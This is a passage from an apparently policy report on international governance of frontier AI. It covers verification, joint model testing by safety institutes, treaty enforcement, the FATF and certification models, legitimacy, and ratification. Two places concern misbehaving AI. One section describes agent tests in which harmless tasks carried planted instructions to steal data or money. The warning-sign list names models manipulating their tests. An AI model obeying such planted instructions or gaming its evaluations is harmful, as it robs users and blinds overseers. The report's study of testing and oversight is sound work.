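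The two precedents were also easier than AI in some respects. Euratom's members were allies, and Argentina and Brazil had lost much of their interest in a bomb before they let each other's inspectors in. Nuclear material is in one place at a time, whereas a single model can be trained in two countries at once, with only data crossing the border. A verification system for AI would therefore need to match records by model as well as by chip. It would also have to do so within months, while both nuclear partnerships took at least seven years to complete. ABACC suggests that the quickest route is for the two rivals to exchange inspectors first and add an international body later.

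### What the AI safety institutes do together

The nearest thing to shared inspection in AI is a network of government institutes that test models. The United States founded it in November 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the new name, and that Britain would coordinate the network, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

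The network has run three joint tests, all mainly to improve methods:

- In November 2024 members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to make things up. Small differences in method could change the results, as TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported.
- The next test examined whether results change with the language of the questions. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and Britain as its leaders.
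- The latest covered AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, list nine participants, without the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

In the fraud and leakage part of the latest test, the institutes gave two models tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, and others were innocent but contained a planted instruction to steal data or money. Two other models judged the results, and human reviewers checked their judgments. The institutes also had to write simulated versions of the tools the agents used and decide how much of the code to translate for each language.

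These details would matter a great deal if an agreement set limits based on what models can do. If development had to stop once a model completed half of a set of dangerous tasks, an American institute might measure 53 per cent and a Chinese one 47 per cent for the same model, simply because they had given it different instructions or tools. In July 2026 the network finished its first shared guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. Its next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

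Sharing methods with China would be harder. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists "counter authoritarian influence" as one aim of American participation in the network, which does not encourage China to join. The network's guidance is public, though, so Chinese testers could adopt the same methods without joining. The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing would be a natural place to suggest this, since Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models.

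## Enforcement and legitimacy

Once inspectors agree that a country has broken a limit, someone has to impose a penalty that outweighs what the country gained. The one-page accord that Trump and six companies signed in September states no consequences for a company that ignores it, although Trump called it "morally binding" (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can decide how far their own oversight goes. A company might keep such a promise to protect its reputation, but a government that feared losing the AI race would want a firmer commitment from its rival.

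Enforcement also depends on legitimacy. Countries that had no part in writing a rule have little reason to help punish those who break it, and some of them might sell the offender chips or electricity.

### Penalties and who could block them

| Penalty | Where it would come from | Who could block or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal withdrawal: the other side resumes development | US–China channel | Nobody, but the agreement may end |
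| Loss of chips and chip-making machines | Club of supplier states | Any one of the main suppliers; smugglers; Chinese chipmakers |
| Public listing of offenders | A technical body, perhaps with G20 backing | Any member, if the body decides by consensus |
| Tariffs or import bans | National governments | Nobody has a veto, but the target can retaliate |
| UN sanctions | Security Council | Any of the five permanent members |

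Reciprocal withdrawal is the most credible threat, because a government that discovers cheating will want to resume development anyway. It is disproportionate to a small breach, such as a training run 5 per cent over the limit, so negotiators would need milder steps. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, the United States stopped sending it data on US nuclear forces and cancelled Russian inspectors' visas, but both governments said they would stay under the limit on warheads. An injured party to an AI agreement could respond in a similarly limited way, by raising its own cap by the amount of the breach.

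None of the other penalties would work well against the United States. It can veto UN sanctions, and the Netherlands and Taiwan would be unlikely to cut off a country they rely on for defence. China has more leverage because American manufacturers need its rare earths. When Beijing widened its controls on them in October 2025, Washington agreed within weeks to suspend a new rule against subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms, and Beijing suspended the wider controls. An agreement could specify in advance which exports each side may withhold after a proven breach. The two governments have already used export controls against each other, so neither would doubt that they work.

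### What the record of treaties shows

The largest test of whether treaties achieve their aims is a 2022 paper by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman says the team searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects among 24,096 records. The studies covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The team converted the results to a common statistical scale to compare effects across areas such as child labour and trade.

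Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and the sea, and security had no measurable effect as groups. Within these five fields, enforcement procedures such as financial sanctions or expulsion were associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have weaker effects, and those from the OECD and the World Trade Organization did better than those from UN agencies.

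These findings are discouraging for plans that rely on disclosure, such as the Manchester Compact or company reports to the OECD. The convention on children's rights had the most harmful results, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, because they face few consequences for ignoring them. A government could sign a slowdown agreement for the same reason and keep racing.

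The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the US–Soviet missile treaties, which are the closest precedents for a US–China deal. The OECD and the World Trade Organization mostly write economic treaties, so their good results may be due more to the subject than to the forum. Governments may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding penalties to an AI agreement would help less than the comparison suggests.

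### When a choice of institutions weakens the rules

If several bodies enforce limits on AI, a state may pick the most lenient. Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom?*, worked out when this happens. In Pratt's model, each state has a preferred level of strictness, p, between 0 and 1. An institution sets a standard, s, and gives a benefit, b, to every state that meets it. A state whose p is below s gains b − (s − p) by complying.

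Suppose a state prefers a strictness of 0.6, and a body with a standard of 0.8 offers a benefit of 0.3. Complying is worth the benefit minus the gap between the standard and the state's preference, or 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the state tightens its rules. Then a lenient body opens with a standard of 0.5 and the same benefit. The state's preferred rules already meet this standard, so it collects the full 0.3 and stops trying to meet the stricter one. If the strict body raised its benefit to 0.6, complying with it would be worth 0.4, so the state would tighten its rules again.

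Pratt tested the idea on election monitors and development banks. A strict monitor's approval is worth more than a lenient one's, but a loan is worth much the same whichever bank makes it. Pratt compared countries that gained access to a new institution with similar countries that did not, before and after the change. A new election monitor raised election quality by 0.244 points on an eight-point scale, in a sample of 1,901 country-years. A new development bank changed an index of economic regulation by 0.039, in a sample of 796, which was not distinguishable from zero. Even the effect on elections was small, at 0.07 standard deviations for a comparable change. Pratt studied mainly weaker states, which cannot easily found institutions of their own, so the result may not hold for the United States or China.

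For AI, the model suggests that a strict American-led club could coexist with a more lenient Chinese-led group as long as the club's chips were much better. That advantage would shrink as Chinese chips improved.

A body with recognised authority over the others also helps. More than twenty organisations write international rules on banking, accounting and securities under the Financial Stability Board, and governments rarely play them off against one another. No organisation has that authority over the rules on plant genes, and governments have long exploited the contradictions between them. But a senior body is not essential. During the euro crisis, the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund dealt jointly with indebted countries. None of the three was in charge, but the creditor governments made them cooperate, and the borrowers changed their policies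 substantially. The United States and China could make an AI inspectorate and a group of chip suppliers cooperate in the same way if they funded both.

### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, shows how a small body can change the behaviour of countries outside it. The G7 founded it in 1989. It has about 40 members, including the United States and China, a small secretariat at the OECD and no founding treaty. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, recommends it as a pattern for the Hiroshima AI process. It works as follows:

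1. Members agree on standards, for example that banks must know who their customers are. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, mostly through regional bodies.
2. Experts from other countries examine a country's laws and whether the authorities actually apply them, much as the OECD's bribery examiners do.
3. A country with serious weaknesses usually gets about a year to correct them. If it does not, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees an action plan with its government.
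4. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF asks all countries to take protective measures against them. At the end of 2025, the black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

Banks impose most of the penalty for being listed by the FATF, which does not issue fines. They treat payments involving a listed country as risky and charge more for them or refuse them. A 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Pakistan, which is not a member, was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. To get off it, Pakistan completed 34 required actions and prosecuted leaders of armed groups that it had long tolerated, including Hafiz Saeed, whom India and the United States accuse of planning the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

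Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's risk group, argues in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026) that AI governance should copy this system. In Wagman's account, it changed behaviour on a large scale without a decades-long ratification process, by giving duties to both governments and companies in a coalition wide enough to make evasion costly. Wagman proposes that panels of public and private experts judge AI companies and countries by results, and that those that comply gain market access. Wagman considers a US–China understanding essential but would add a wider coalition, such as the G20, to keep up the pressure.

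### A pact between rivals who expect cheating

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies this experience to the two leading powers. She doubts that they could negotiate a permanent speed limit. They would instead agree on warning signs and on which kinds of development must slow or stop when those signs appear. Her possible signs include:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself
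- models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

The two governments could agree on this list without agreeing about privacy, censorship or military AI, because neither would benefit from losing control of its own systems. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but she wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each side complies out of self-interest.

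Suppose cheating gains a state g, the others detect it in time with probability q, and the penalty is F. The threat deters if

qF > g

If a state gains 10 from a breach and inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be more than 20 to deter it. If they catch a fifth, the penalty must be more than 50. Two great powers can impose only limited penalties on each other short of war, so beyond some point better detection is the only way to strengthen the threat.

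The difficult part of Wagman's plan is deciding when a warning sign has appeared. By August 2026, Anthropic had already reported rapid growth in the share of its research led by AI, so a pact that treated such growth as a trigger might require the company to stop on the day it took effect. Some people would welcome that, but governments that did not want to stop at once would choose a higher trigger, and might set it too high to ever be reached. A company close to the trigger would also have a reason to understate AI's contribution. Both governments would therefore have to agree on the numbers, and on who measures them, before signing.

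### Where the comparison with finance fails

A government gains little from letting criminals launder money through its banks, and it attracts investment by stopping them. A government that broke a limit on AI development, however, might gain a decisive advantage. Markets would probably not punish it, since investors would want shares in the company that had pulled ahead. Governments would have to create any market penalty themselves, through rules on chips or access to customers.

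The FATF has never put its heaviest pressure on the strongest states. In 2016 its evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF never put the country on its grey or black list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By the end of 2025 its members had not agreed to blacklist Russia, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. In an AI agreement, listing would work best on countries tempted to host developers escaping the rules, because those countries have much more to lose from bad publicity than the United States or China.

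Money laundering also continues despite these rules. A 2011 UN study estimated that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money that passed through the financial system. Countries can tolerate that failure rate in banking because one more laundered million does limited harm, but one undetected training run could defeat the purpose of a slowdown.

Wagman rejects nuclear arms control as a model because states ran weapons programmes at identifiable sites, while companies build AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. This is a good objection for most uses of AI, but it is weaker for the largest training runs, which need so much power and so many chips that inspectors can find the buildings.

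### Certifying whole countries

An international body could also inspect how governments supervise AI companies and leave the companies themselves to national regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulators enforce minimum standards. Other countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

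The model comes partly from aviation. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits national safety authorities, and regulators in large markets use its standards to decide which foreign airlines to admit. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration judged that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of those standards, so Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023. Similarly, ports can delay or turn away ships from countries that neglect international standards.

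Trager and colleagues would also require a country, after some lead time, to write the import and export bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Governments usually prefer to leave sanctions to others, but under this rule a government that did so would face the bans itself. The proposal would be cheap for poor countries, which could have the organisation's inspectors monitor local companies. Companies' secrets would be safer because domestic regulators would do most of the inspecting.

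This approach would help keep developers from moving to lax countries, but it would do much less to restrain the country that leads in AI. Most economies already use American AI, and few governments would ban every product made with its help if the United States lost its certificate. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which AI had written the software in a machine. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could try to escape it by placing a frontier laboratory under military control. A slowdown agreement would therefore need a separate limit on the laboratories that the American and Chinese governments run.

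Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit, while a smaller group started its own version in parallel. More than three years later, no such organisation exists.

### The right to set the pace

In his work on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy. A rule has input legitimacy when the people it affects, or governments that represent them, had a fair say in making it. It has output legitimacy when it solves a problem they care about without burdening them too much. An agreement between the United States and China would have very little input legitimacy for people in other countries, so it would have to earn output legitimacy.

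The FATF's record gives outsiders reason to worry, and most of the countries that have promised to follow its standards are not members. Some banks have responded to the standards by closing the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms in poor countries, because checking them costs more than they bring in. Some governments have used laws against terrorist financing to harass their critics. The FATF began studying these side effects in 2021, more than thirty years after it was founded.

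Some proposals for AI would give outsiders even less say. SCSP, an American think tank, suggests a body whose full members would be companies and the countries that are home to the most advanced models. States together would hold twice as many votes as companies, and each state's share would depend on how many qualifying companies it had. Suppose there are ten such companies, six American and four Chinese, with one vote each. The United States would have 40 per cent of the votes, China about 27 per cent and the companies 33 per cent. If the companies voted with their governments, the American side would have 60 per cent and could win every simple-majority vote. India, Brazil and Nigeria would have no vote unless they became home to such a model. China and most other countries would be unlikely to accept these terms.

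Trager and colleagues write that private organisations often act faster and more effectively than broad intergovernmental ones but have less legitimacy. They propose a governing board of frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society groups. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes. An AI body could similarly give countries without frontier developers their own chamber, with real power over how benefits are shared but only a consultative role on thresholds.

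Supporters of a quick deal reply that delay harms the excluded countries too, since people in Kenya or Bolivia would suffer from uncontrolled AI as much as Americans would. This is a strong argument if dangerous systems are only two years away. But it also suits the two governments that would write the rules, and it justifies acting first better than keeping control afterwards. An early agreement would be easier to defend if it expired after a few years unless a wider group renewed it.

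The ozone treaty shows how a small group can win over countries that doubted its terms. China and India at first stayed out because replacing the banned chemicals would have been expensive for their growing industries. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs and gave rich and developing countries the same number of seats on its executive committee. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A comparable AI fund could pay for access to medical or educational models in countries that agreed not to host training that the agreement prohibits.

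The United States also affects an international organisation's legitimacy by staying out of it. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expects American hostility to global AI governance to increase China's influence in international organisations and possibly make those organisations less influential. Countries that wanted a say could then have one in an organisation with little power.

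### Whether a promise outlasts the government that made it

American law offers several ways to make an international commitment, and the easiest to adopt are also the easiest to abandon.

| Form | Approval needed | Precedent | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of senators voting | New START, approved 71–26 in 2010 | The president can withdraw under the treaty's terms |
| Agreement approved by law | Majorities in both houses of Congress | The first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles, 1972 | The president can probably withdraw, but the law stays until Congress repeals it |
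| Executive agreement | None beyond the president's own authority | Paris climate agreement, 2016 | The next president can leave |
| Political commitment | None | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Either side can stop at any time |

If every senator votes, 34 can defeat a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, which left it far short of the two thirds it needed. A president might prefer an executive agreement, but a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that obliges the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments. Lawyers would argue over whether a frontier model is an armament, especially if the government had called it one to control it.

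Domestic legislation would last longest. If Congress gave an agency the power to license large training runs, a president who left the international agreement would still have to enforce the law or persuade Congress to change it. Congress can also try to make withdrawal harder. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested that rule.

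China's constitution gives the power to ratify important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The committee follows the Communist Party's leadership, so approval would be easy once Xi wanted an agreement. Foreign governments would worry more about whether China would keep its commitments, because no independent court or opposition party could force a future leader to do so. Britain and China both ratified a 1984 treaty on Hong Kong's future, but in 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said it no longer had any practical significance. Washington could fairly cite this case, though Beijing could reply that the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

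Less formal cooperation has depended heavily on the leaders. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes the 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons as brief and non-binding, but a bigger step than Washington and Beijing had taken on any other common issue in a decade and a half. Climate cooperation shrank sharply when Trump withdrew his support in his first term, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Joint research on AI governance has lasted longer because foundations and universities can pay for it. It could keep experts on both sides in touch when relations are bad, but it cannot bind either government.

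Ratification may matter less than lawyers assume. Poirier and Hoffman found that studies measured larger effects when a treaty was signed than when it was ratified or took effect. They suggest that negotiating and signing change governments' behaviour by themselves. Some governments may have changed their policies before they signed, but the finding still supports applying an AI agreement from the day of signature while legislators debate ratification.

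### Scoring the venues

The scores below run from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong) and are judgements, not measurements. They assume that the governments a venue needs want a slowdown, which the US government currently does not. Enforcement scores depend mainly on whether a venue could penalise the United States and China, and verification scores on what access it could obtain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes between two states that check each other and a body with inspection rights in every member state, which needs much more machinery.

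| Venue | Speed | Legitimacy | Enforcement | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | 4: only two parties, though a quarrel over trade or Taiwan could stop the talks | 2: everyone else lives with rules they did not write | 3: each side can resume development or withhold exports, but no neutral judge settles disputes | 4: only these governments can open the largest data centres, though they have no joint inspectors yet |
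| Club led by the United States | 4: members can use existing export licences | 2: outsiders face conditions set by suppliers, and China sees a hostile bloc | 3: losing chips hurts most countries, but China is finding substitutes and the club cannot restrain its leader | 3: members hold factory and sales records but cannot enter Chinese data centres |
| United Nations | 2: treaties take years, although the Security Council can act in days if no permanent member objects | 4: nearly every state has a voice, but five have a veto | 2: sanctions can bind every state except those with a veto | 2: it could found an inspectorate, but only slowly |
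| OECD | 3: staff and reporting systems exist, but China is not a member | 2: its members are mostly rich countries | 1: peer pressure is its main tool, and strong states can ignore it | 2: it collects company reports but does not audit them |
| Council of Europe | 2: its AI convention took about two years to write and still awaits ratifications | 3: outsiders can join and human rights are central, but most of the world did not help write its rules | 1: its AI convention has no penalties and wide exceptions for security and research | 1: parties mostly report on themselves |
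| G20 | 3: it acted within months in 2008 and 2009, but the Manchester Compact is not due until November 2027 | 3: both leading powers and several large developing countries belong, but most states do not | 2: it has no penalties but could back a listing body, as it does the FATF | 1: it has no permanent staff or inspectors |
| Several bodies together | 3: US–China limits could start early, while a universal treaty would take years | 4: a treaty open to all gives others a voice, though after the main limits are set | 4: lost chips, public listing and resumed development can reinforce one another | 4: each body can open different records, provided that they share one registry |
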